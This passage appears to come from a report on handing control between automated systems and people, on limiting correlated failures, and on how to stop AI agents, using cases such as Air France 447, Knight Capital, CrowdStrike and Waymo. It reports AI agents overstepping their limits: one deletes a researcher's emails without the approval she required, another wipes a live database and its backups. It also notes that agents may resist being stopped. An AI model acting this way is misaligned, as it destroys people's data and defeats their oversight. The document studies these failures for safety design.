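United Nations Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, where the driver must supervise and remains responsible throughout, as in Volvo's experiments. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive without the driver's supervision at up to 130 kilometres an hour, on roads that physically separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists.

When such a system reaches its limit, it must issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. It must strengthen the warning within four seconds and keep driving in the meantime. Any film or game on the car's own displays stops as soon as the demand begins. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the demand, or sooner if the system or vehicle has a severe failure. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally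 braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 to stop at the fallback's braking rate. The handover and fallback together therefore take about 520 metres, compared with about 200 at 60 kilometres an hour. The car can start a handover early enough for a motorway exit, which it can locate on a map, but not for a load that has just fallen off a truck 100 metres ahead. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent.

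Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but Merat's drivers needed much longer to steer steadily, and a few of Eriksson and Stanton's needed more than ten seconds just to take control. The fallback protects these slower drivers but puts others at some risk, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. The regulation now lets suitably equipped cars change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

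On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted broader rules for automated driving that also cover driverless cars. They consist of a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law, and a parallel Regulation 185. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. But a treaty notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. Regulation 185 will fail only if more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

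According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that relies on a driver as backup must verify that the driver is ready before it transfers control. If the driver is unavailable or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted that the draft global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements, so manufacturers will presumably have to justify their own warning times. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that a comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" means little unless regulators define how to measure it. It also wanted crash reports to state whether the car had asked the driver to intervene.

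It is hard to check whether a driver is ready to take over. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises working papers that count looking at relevant areas, such as the windscreen or mirrors, as one sign of readiness. The 21 Volvo drivers who crashed would have passed a test that checked only whether they were looking at the road. A stricter test would require a response that shows understanding, such as steering towards the open lane. This would take longer, so the system would have to recognise its limit earlier or keep control for longer.

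### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, the autopilot of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disconnected and left the pilots in control with no transition. It disconnected because the airspeed readings disagreed, probably after ice crystals blocked the probes. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, so only two copilots were in the cockpit. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the Atlantic almost two years later.

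| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot in the right seat takes the controls and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speed readings |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display is correct again. The aircraft has climbed about 2,000 feet and lost about 50 knots |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The copilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling up |
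| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| 1 minute 32 seconds | The other copilot takes the controls. The first takes them back almost at once, without announcing it |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stops |
| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The copilot pushes the nose down, and the stall warning starts again |
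| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Nobody in the cockpit identified the stall. The stall warning became misleading because the computers rejected the sensor readings once the measured speed was very low. The warning stopped in the worst part of the stall and returned when the copilot finally lowered the nose.

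The pilots had the controls within a second or so but never adequately understood what was happening. At the handover, the aircraft was flying level and only the speed readings were wrong. Holding the nose and thrust roughly where they were would probably have kept it safe until the readings returned. An autopilot that had done this for another minute, while displaying that the speeds were unreliable, would have given the crew time to think. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's finding that "inappropriate control inputs" destabilised the aircraft, but the BEA also cited the lack of a clear display showing that the computers had found the speeds inconsistent. Instead, the crew got a series of messages about the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust.

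#### A useful summary

A person taking over needs to know what the system was doing, what has changed, what it can no longer do and how long the situation will stay safe if they do nothing. For Air France 447, the message could have been "Speed readings unreliable. Keep nose and thrust steady." The AI agent moving the customer records would report how many it had moved, which it could not convert, and that the old database would stay in service until somebody decided.

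Hospitals have tested this idea on handovers between doctors. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) trained junior doctors at nine hospitals to hand over patients in a fixed order: how ill the patient is, a summary, the tasks to do, and what might go wrong and what to do then. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points back. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while the time spent on handovers did not change significantly. The study compared the hospitals before and after the training, without a control group, so other improvements may have contributed. Repeating the main points tests readiness better than clicking "Accept", because a doctor who has misunderstood is likely to reveal it.

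When an AI agent hands over to an engineer, an ordinary program should fill in the facts in the summary from the log it keeps of the agent's actions. An agent that has misunderstood its task may describe its progress wrongly and pass the misunderstanding on to the engineer.

### Keeping the skill to take over

The copilot who was flying Air France 447 had logged 368 hours in the six months before the accident, with 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes during each takeoff and landing, he did so for less than three hours in total, under 1% of his flying time. The BEA's records show that all three pilots had done a recent simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed. But the BEA listed the copilots' lack of training for this at high altitude, where an aircraft handles differently, as a cause of the accident.

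Mental skills may fade before physical ones. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Someone who has to take over from a machine needs these skills immediately.

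AI assistance may erode skill within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

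In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. The company with the database agent could have its engineers move one batch a month without the agent. They would also need drills in which the agent stops halfway through a task, because working by hand from the start gives no practice in taking over an unfinished job. Zhang and colleagues found that one takeover speeds up the next, which suggests that such drills help. It also suggests that laboratory results overstate how quickly a driver would take over if their last takeover was a year ago.

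### When every car asks at once

So far each system has had its own person. Companies that run large fleets save money by having a few people help many machines, which works as long as the machines need help at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many of its traffic lights dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

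Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the surge in requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of staff answering. If one crossing in ten had prompted a request, staff would have had more than 700 to answer, and long queues form well before a team reaches full capacity.

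Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller outages. On the day of the outage, it suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and it promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews.

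The fallback also has to work when many machines use it at once. One car that waits at a junction holds up a few drivers, but according to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre at Stanford University, some stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. A fleet could instead respond to the total number of unanswered requests. For example, once 50 cars were waiting, the others would stop taking passengers and park while there was still room.

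Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could also cut the mobile network, leaving the cars unable to ask for help. The new UN rules will not settle the matter soon, because the working group left remote assistance for later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

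Many of the requests in San Francisco were probably about the same question, whether the lights in a district were out. One person could answer it for every car in the district, and the cars would have to ask again after a set time. The backlog would largely disappear, but if that person was wrong, every car would act on the mistake.

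## Limit how far one error can be copied

One wrong answer sent to every robotaxi in a district is a single mistake, but the harm depends on how many cars follow it and for how long. The same is true of any action that many machines repeat:

Actions taken before anyone intervenes = copies × actions per minute × response time

Suppose a company runs 500 AI agents that each take two actions a minute, and its staff need 12 minutes to stop them. The agents take 500 × 2 × 12 = 12,000 actions in that time. If they all have the same fault, all 12,000 may be wrong.

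Halving any of the three numbers halves the total. Response time is usually the hardest to reduce, because somebody has to notice and understand the problem. The owners can choose the number of agents and their speed before anything goes wrong. If they start with five agents instead of 500, the exposure falls to 120 actions. To get the same result with 500 agents, the staff would have to respond in about seven seconds.

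The formula assumes that wrong actions occur at a steady rate. If each one triggers more, as when two armies' automated weapons return each other's fire, every minute of delay does more harm than the one before.

### When every copy is wrong together

Suppose 1,000 machines each make the wrong decision 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, they make about 10 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), so the total will almost always be below 20. If the machines are identical and all receive the same input, they all make the same decision. The average is still 10, but they make no errors 99 times out of 100 and 1,000 errors the other time. Engineers worry about shared failures because a team that can repair 20 mistakes may be unable to repair 1,000.

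Testing one machine cannot reveal the difference, since its error rate is 1% in both cases. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two machines' errors raises the standard deviation of the number of failures from 3 to about 32. The share of machines that fail then varies as much as it would among ten independent machines.

Identical machines fail together only if the input that causes the failure reaches all of them. Two warehouse robots with the same software may fail on different days because they meet different obstacles, but a power cut that turns off every traffic light in a city gives a whole fleet of self-driving cars the same problem at once.

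Many errors can also accumulate without a common cause. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* notes that labs run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small failure rate can produce that many incidents. Agents that can communicate may also lead one another into the same error, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

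### Different models, same mistakes

Using AI models from several developers may not prevent shared failure, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

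Models from the same developer made more of the same errors. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. If that trend has continued, replacing two old models with two more accurate ones makes errors rarer but makes each model a weaker check on the other.

Two models can share more errors than random choice would produce simply because some questions have a wrong answer that most models pick. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter baseline. Each model answers every question five times, and the method compares two models' shared errors with how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. This helps distinguish a misleading question from a real similarity between two models. A planner should worry about both, since a misleading alarm could lead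 every model to the same error.

Two other studies show that consulting a second or third model may add little. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that level, averaging three equally accurate models is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

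These figures come from exam questions and forecasts, and some of the models are several generations old, so they may not hold for emergency decisions. They are still a good reason not to multiply two models' miss rates as if their errors were independent. A planner can make the same mistake with a script and the person backing it up.

The same problem affects a model that checks another model's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A guard model can therefore miss the errors it shares with the agent it guards.

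### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of one faulty program. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

| Time | What happened | What could have stopped it |
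|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2005 | Knight retires an order program called Power Peg but leaves it on its servers. It later moves the counter that told the program when an order was complete | Deleting the program, or testing it again |
| From July 27, 2012 | A technician fails to copy new software to one of eight servers | A second person checking the servers |
| August 1, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff receive 97 before trading opens | Somebody reading the emails |
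| 9:30 a.m. | Trading opens. Customers' orders restart Power Peg on the eighth server, and it keeps buying and selling after it has filled them | An automatic halt on the firm's total position |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while trading continues. They remove the new software from the seven correct servers, which then start Power Peg too | Disconnecting first and looking for the cause afterwards |

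The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 89,000 a minute. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Each minute that people took to respond cost Knight about $10 million on average.

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy, and Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control. If the position grew steadily, it passed that limit in about one second. The limit may have been too tight for an automatic halt, but even an automatic $100 million limit would have stopped the program in about 40 seconds. If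 the losses grew in proportion, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

The SEC also described a simpler control, which compares the orders leaving the system with those that entered it. A program could have stopped trading when it had bought more shares than customers had asked for, without any rules specific to Power Peg.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million in the agency's first case under its rule on controls for firms with direct access to markets.

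### An update on 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. In 2024 the company released new program code in stages, beginning with its own machines, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent files describing newly discovered attack techniques to everyone at once so that they would take effect quickly, and one of those files caused the crash. This account draws on CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and its fuller *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

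| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2024 | CrowdStrike releases code that supplies 20 inputs to a new kind of detection rule, whose definition calls for 21 |
| March 5 to April 24 | The new kind of rule passes a stress test, and four rules of this kind work normally. None of them uses the 21st input |
| July 19, 04:09 | CrowdStrike sends out two more rules. One uses the 21st input, so the software reads beyond the end of its data and Windows crashes |
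| July 19, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws the file |
| July 29 | About 99% of the Windows machines running the software are online again |

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*), less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike's staff withdrew the file within 78 minutes, which would be a respectable response to many emergencies, but by then an average of about 109,000 machines a minute had crashed. Withdrawing the file did not repair those machines, and many had to be fixed by hand.

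In February, CrowdStrike could have prevented the crash by counting the inputs automatically, a check it has since added. Even without knowing about the fault, it could have limited the damage on July 19 by sending the file to a small group of machines first. The four earlier rules that had given the company confidence were poor evidence because none of them used the part that failed.

### An agent that kept retrying

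A single AI agent can also repeat an error thousands of times. One example in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security business Mandiant, is an accounting agent. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive requests to other software in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

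*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes how it began. A global financial company had given the agent access to its billing databases to reconcile its accounts. A formatting tool failed on a corrupted empty entry, and the agent repeatedly tried to correct it. This account appears in a vendor's newsletter, and Mandiant did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the details.

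Each request cost about $3.30, so none would have looked alarming on its own. A $500 limit would have stopped the agent after about 150 requests, in just over half a minute. The company would have needed to count the requests as the agent made them, because cloud bills often arrive hours late. It could also have set the agent to hand the record to a person after, say, three failed attempts.

### Five seconds in May 2010

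On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes, in what traders call the flash crash. It began in the market for E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) analyses the trading records and quotes the official timeline from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

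| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, and the price falls 5.1% |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' waiting orders are down to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically pauses trading in the contract |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices stabilise and start to rise |
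| 3:08 | The contract is back near its earlier price |

The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when trading became frantic. The fund company could have stopped the cycle earlier by setting a minimum price, and the exchange could have done so with a pause that triggered sooner.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. When prices were about to move, these programs took the last available contracts ahead of slower traders. Making any of them faster would not have brought back the missing buyers, because each program was reacting to price changes that the others were helping to cause. People could not have understood what was happening in time either, and regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation.

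The pause was simpler than the trading programs and did not depend on knowing why prices were falling. CME Group (2010) argued that it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back. CME was praising its own mechanism, but a presentation by the SEC and CFTC (2010) also dates the rebound from the pause. The recovery may have had other causes, such as bargain hunters arriving at the same moment, but it did not begin because the big seller had finished. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the seller's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

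The pause did not cover individual shares. Some kept falling after the futures recovered, and between 2:40 and 3:00 traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. This is only weak evidence that the pause helped, because individual shares also had fewer buyers to begin with.

A crude pause is likely to work better than faster programs or live judgement when the programs' speed is causing the damage and a brief stop does little harm. The length of the pause also matters. Five seconds was too short for investors to fear being trapped, unlike the 15-minute halts that seem to have sped up selling in China in 2016. Knight needed a halt that lasted until a person had found the cause, because its program would have resumed with the same fault after a five-second pause.

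### What a 1% first stage saves, and what it costs

If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines first and stopped when they crashed, only about 85,000 would have failed.

That assumes the first stage always reveals the fault. If it revealed the fault only 90% of the time, the expected number of crashes would be 0.9 × 85,000 + 0.1 × 8,500,000, or about 927,000. That is still 89% fewer than 8.5 million, but nearly all of the remaining crashes come from faults the first stage misses. A company would therefore gain more from improving detection in the first stage than from shrinking it further.

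The wait between stages also has to be longer than the time it takes to withdraw a bad file. If CrowdStrike had released the file to everyone else after an hour, and its staff had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw it, the other machines could have received it for 18 minutes. At the average rate of the real outage, about 2 million of them would have crashed. A script can prevent this by starting the next stage only if the machines in the first stage keep reporting that they work. It has to treat a missing report as a failure, because a crashed machine can't send one.

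Staging delays protection for the other 99% of machines. Suppose one update in 1,000 is faulty, a crash costs $500 per machine, and an intrusion that the update would have prevented costs $50,000. Staging then saves an average of 50 cents ($500 ÷ 1,000) for each machine that waits. A one-hour wait costs the same 50 cents if the chance of an intrusion in that hour is one in 100,000, which is about 85 intrusions an hour across 8.5 million machines. If the attack is spreading more slowly than that, the wait is worthwhile. For a one-day wait, the break-even rate is just under four intrusions an hour. An update against an attack already under way should therefore have a short first stage, while a routine improvement can wait for days.

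CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for these files, with a waiting period at each stage, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

A first stage is useful only if it resembles what comes later. Knight installed its software over several days, but the orders that exposed the missing copy did not arrive until August 1. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, let an AI agent called OpenClaw work on her real email after weeks of success with a small test inbox. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but it removed hundreds of emails from her inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation that the real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the session and lost her instruction as a result. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher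 recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her as saying that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

A larger first stage is more likely to reveal rare faults. A fault that crashes one machine in 10,000 would probably crash eight or nine machines in a first stage of 85,000, but it would almost certainly go unnoticed in a first stage of 100.

### Limits, compartments and variety

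A rate limit reduces the number of wrong actions taken before anyone responds, whatever the fault is. If the company with 500 agents can tolerate 600 wrong actions and needs 12 minutes to respond, it can allow 50 actions a minute across all agents. That leaves each agent one action every ten minutes, which is too slow for most work. The company can apply the low limit only to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, and let the agents read files without a limit. A separate limit for each agent would not be enough, because the total would rise with each new agent.

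Spending limits also protect against thieves. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a criminal who used stolen access keys to make more than 500,000 requests to AI models in less than eight hours, which left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. At that pace, a daily limit of $10,000 would have cut off the thief in about five minutes. Another group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger security alerts, so a company cannot count on noticing the theft before the spending starts.

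If the company divides its 500 agents into ten compartments with separate passwords and databases, a corrupted record in one database can mislead only 50 agents. Those 50 take 1,200 actions in 12 minutes, compared with 12,000 for all 500. But compartments do not help if the same fault enters all of them. In July 2024, a faulty file from one supplier crashed computers at many separate organisations. The company should therefore also update its compartments on different days.

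Using different systems makes total failure rarer but partial failure more common. Suppose half of 1,000 machines use one system and half use another, and each system fails on 1% of inputs, affecting every machine that uses it. If the failures are independent, all 1,000 machines fail together on one input in 10,000, instead of one in 100 with a single system. But exactly 500 machines fail on about 2% of inputs, and the average is still 10 errors per input. If the second system instead fails on half the inputs that defeat the first, all 1,000 machines fail together on one input in 200, and about half the benefit is lost. Using two systems makes sense when losing every machine is much more than twice as bad as losing half, as it is for a hospital that can move patients between two sets of equipment. It makes less sense if the second system is much less reliable, or if staff who have to learn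 two systems make more mistakes with both.

### Halt on the total

Most of Knight's orders would have looked ordinary one at a time, and so would the accounting agent's requests. A control that checks each action separately can approve all of them even when the total is far too large. The company also needs a script that adds up actions, spending or errors across all copies and stops the copies when the total is too high.

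The company can use the calculation for independent machines to set the threshold. If 1,000 machines make 10 errors an hour on average, a halt at 25 errors in an hour would trip by chance about once in 24,000 hours, which is less than once in two years. If a shared failure makes all the machines go wrong one after another, the halt stops them after 25 errors instead of 1,000. This works only if the script can count errors quickly. Where errors take days to discover, the script can count something that rises with them, such as refunds, deletions or repeated attempts at the same task. These also rise for ordinary reasons, such as the end of the month, so the company should check the threshold against its busiest days.

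A halt triggered by the company's total error count can itself become a shared failure, because a faulty counter could stop every machine. Setting a lower threshold for each group of machines and a higher one for the whole company reduces this risk. If ten groups of 100 machines each average one error an hour, a halt at seven errors in an hour would trip by chance in some group about once every 1,200 hours (seven weeks). That halt would stop only a tenth of the work, and a fault that spreads through several groups would still reach the company's limit of 25.

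## Stop an AI agent that is misbehaving

A company that decides to halt its agents still has to work out what to switch off. An agent runs across several computers, often at different companies, and it may already have sent instructions that other systems will carry out after the agent stops.

### What has to stop

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A program on the company's server sends each invoice to a model run by an AI provider, and the model replies with a payment instruction. The program then uses the company's bank credentials to send the order to the bank. One morning the invoice format changes, and the agent starts paying bills it has already paid. It sends ten wrong payments a minute, averaging $4,000 each. After 12 minutes a clerk notices, and a colleague switches off the model.

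By then the bank has received 120 wrong orders worth $480,000. It has paid 30 of them, will pay another 60 in its afternoon batch, and has 30 on file for later dates. Switching off the model doesn't cancel the 90 unpaid orders, because the bank no longer needs the agent to complete them. Another $360,000 will leave the account unless somebody tells the bank to stop the payments.

| What to stop | How to stop it | What can still happen |
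|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider or the company blocks further answers | The program carries out instructions it already has |
| The agent's program | An engineer ends it on the server | A timer starts it again |
| Its credentials | The company or the bank cancels the key | The bank completes the orders it has accepted |
| Its network access | A firewall blocks its traffic | The bank completes the orders, and a copy of the agent elsewhere keeps working |
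| Instructions already sent | Staff ask the bank to cancel them | Suppliers keep the money they have received until they return it |

Perez lists six places where people can halt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the processors inside those servers, and the power supply. Halting the agent at any one of them leaves something else running or leaves the effects of its earlier actions in place. Even cutting the power may only stop the local machines and corrupt the logs that would show what happened.

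The order of the steps matters too. If an engineer ends the program after the agent sends a payment but before it records the payment, the agent may pay the same bill again when it restarts. If the company has only one key to its bank account, cancelling that key also locks out the staff who need to withdraw the orders, so staff should have their own key. An agent may also resist being stopped, so none of these steps should depend on its cooperation.

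### From slowing to undoing

People can stop an agent in stages, beginning with the step that is easiest to reverse.

| Step | For the payment agent | Script or person |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Allow one payment a minute | Script, when payments run well above their usual rate |
| Pause | Finish the current payment and start no more | Script, or any employee who sees something wrong |
| Isolate | Cancel its bank key and block its network traffic | Script if two independent signals agree, otherwise the person on call |
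| End | Save the logs, shut the program down and remove its timers | Person |
| Undo | Cancel waiting orders and ask suppliers for refunds | Person, with a script to list the orders |

A script can take the first three steps because staff can reverse them within minutes, so they fall within the pre-authorised limits that suit most agents. If a script had slowed the payment agent after two minutes, the agent would have sent 30 wrong payments instead of 120 by the time the clerk noticed.

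Ending the agent's program destroys whatever it held in memory, which investigators may need. Undoing the agent's work affects outsiders, since a supplier may already have shipped goods after receiving a payment. Two identical payments may also be for two identical deliveries, so a person should check before cancelling. That person has until the bank's afternoon batch, but a script can ask the bank to hold the 60 waiting orders in the meantime.

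The sequence can begin with isolating the agent instead of slowing it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds, using a key issued for a much smaller job. A script would have to isolate such an agent at the first deletion, and even that might be too late. Limits set beforehand, such as backups that the agent's key could not delete, would have worked better.

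Another precaution is to delay when an action becomes final. Perez proposes that the law require a delay for certain actions, so that a transfer waits before it settles, a deletion stays recoverable and a message waits before it goes out. If the payment agent's orders had waited an hour before reaching the bank, staff could have cancelled all 120 when the clerk noticed. Every correct payment would also arrive an hour later, so Perez would limit delays to actions that can do serious harm and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

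Credentials can also expire automatically. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends time-limited keys so that agents do not run indefinitely. If the payment agent's key lasted 15 minutes and a separate program renewed it only after matching payments to unpaid invoices, the agent would lose access after at most 150 wrong payments, even if nobody was watching. Automatic renewal without such a check would give no protection.

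### Four kinds of stop, and four questions

Perez compares AI agents with three older kinds of system that people have learned to stop, and asks the same four questions about each.

| | What can people stop? | Who may stop it? | On what evidence? | Whose knowledge counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once | Anyone present | A danger they can see | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The plant, but only in stages | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds in standards and licences | Certified experts and officials |
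| Railway | One train, while staff manage the others | Passengers raise the alarm, and drivers and controllers act on it | Rules for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agent | Parts of it, while earlier effects remain | Developer, user company and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly what the companies themselves decide is enough | Each party's, with no duty to combine it |

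A single stop button works on an escalator because stopping is quick and usually safe, but it can be dangerous in other systems. In a chemical plant, closing a valve abruptly can cause the explosion the operator was trying to prevent. On a railway, a stopped train becomes an obstacle to the one behind it. An AI agent can pose all of these difficulties at once. The payment agent does so on a small scale, because its program may be halfway through a payment while the bank and the suppliers are acting on what it has sent.

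Nobody in the example can stop everything. The AI provider controls the model, the company controls the program, and the bank controls the orders. The clerk has the best evidence but may have no power. California dealt with a similar gap after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery by requiring refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one. The company in the example could go further and let any employee pause the agent, because a needless pause only delays some payments.

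Before a more drastic step, such as ending the agent or undoing its work, the company should verify the identity of the person ordering it, and do so outside the agent. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

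To find out what happens in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately read the reports on the other 1,400 and judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether something could have stopped it if nothing did. Perez fixed these questions and the rules for resolving disagreements before applying them, and decided the hard cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

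In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing interrupted the system. The table shows how this varied with the system's autonomy. The last column covers incidents where stopping the system was possible in principle but nobody had a way to do it.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop unavailable because nobody had the authority, not because the technology was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 883 | 17.6% | 87% |
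| Helps a person decide | 210 | 22.9% | 58% |
| Autonomous agent | 120 | 31.7% | 14% |
| All | 1,213 | 19.9% | 80% |

Built-in technical cut-offs made only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew 76 systems, as Microsoft did in 2016 with its chatbot Tay, and government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers stopped the other 133. In 340 of the incidents where nothing interrupted the system, a stop was available but nobody used it, as at Davis station.

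The database collects things that went wrong and would seldom include a stop that prevented harm, so a rate of 80% does not mean that four in five attempts to stop AI systems fail. Some of the harms, such as a fatal car crash in 2016, were also over before anybody could react. The higher rate for autonomous agents might mean that people watch them more closely, that they pose more obvious dangers, or that journalists report different kinds of incident about them. With only 120 cases, the true figure for similar incidents could plausibly be from 24% to 40%.

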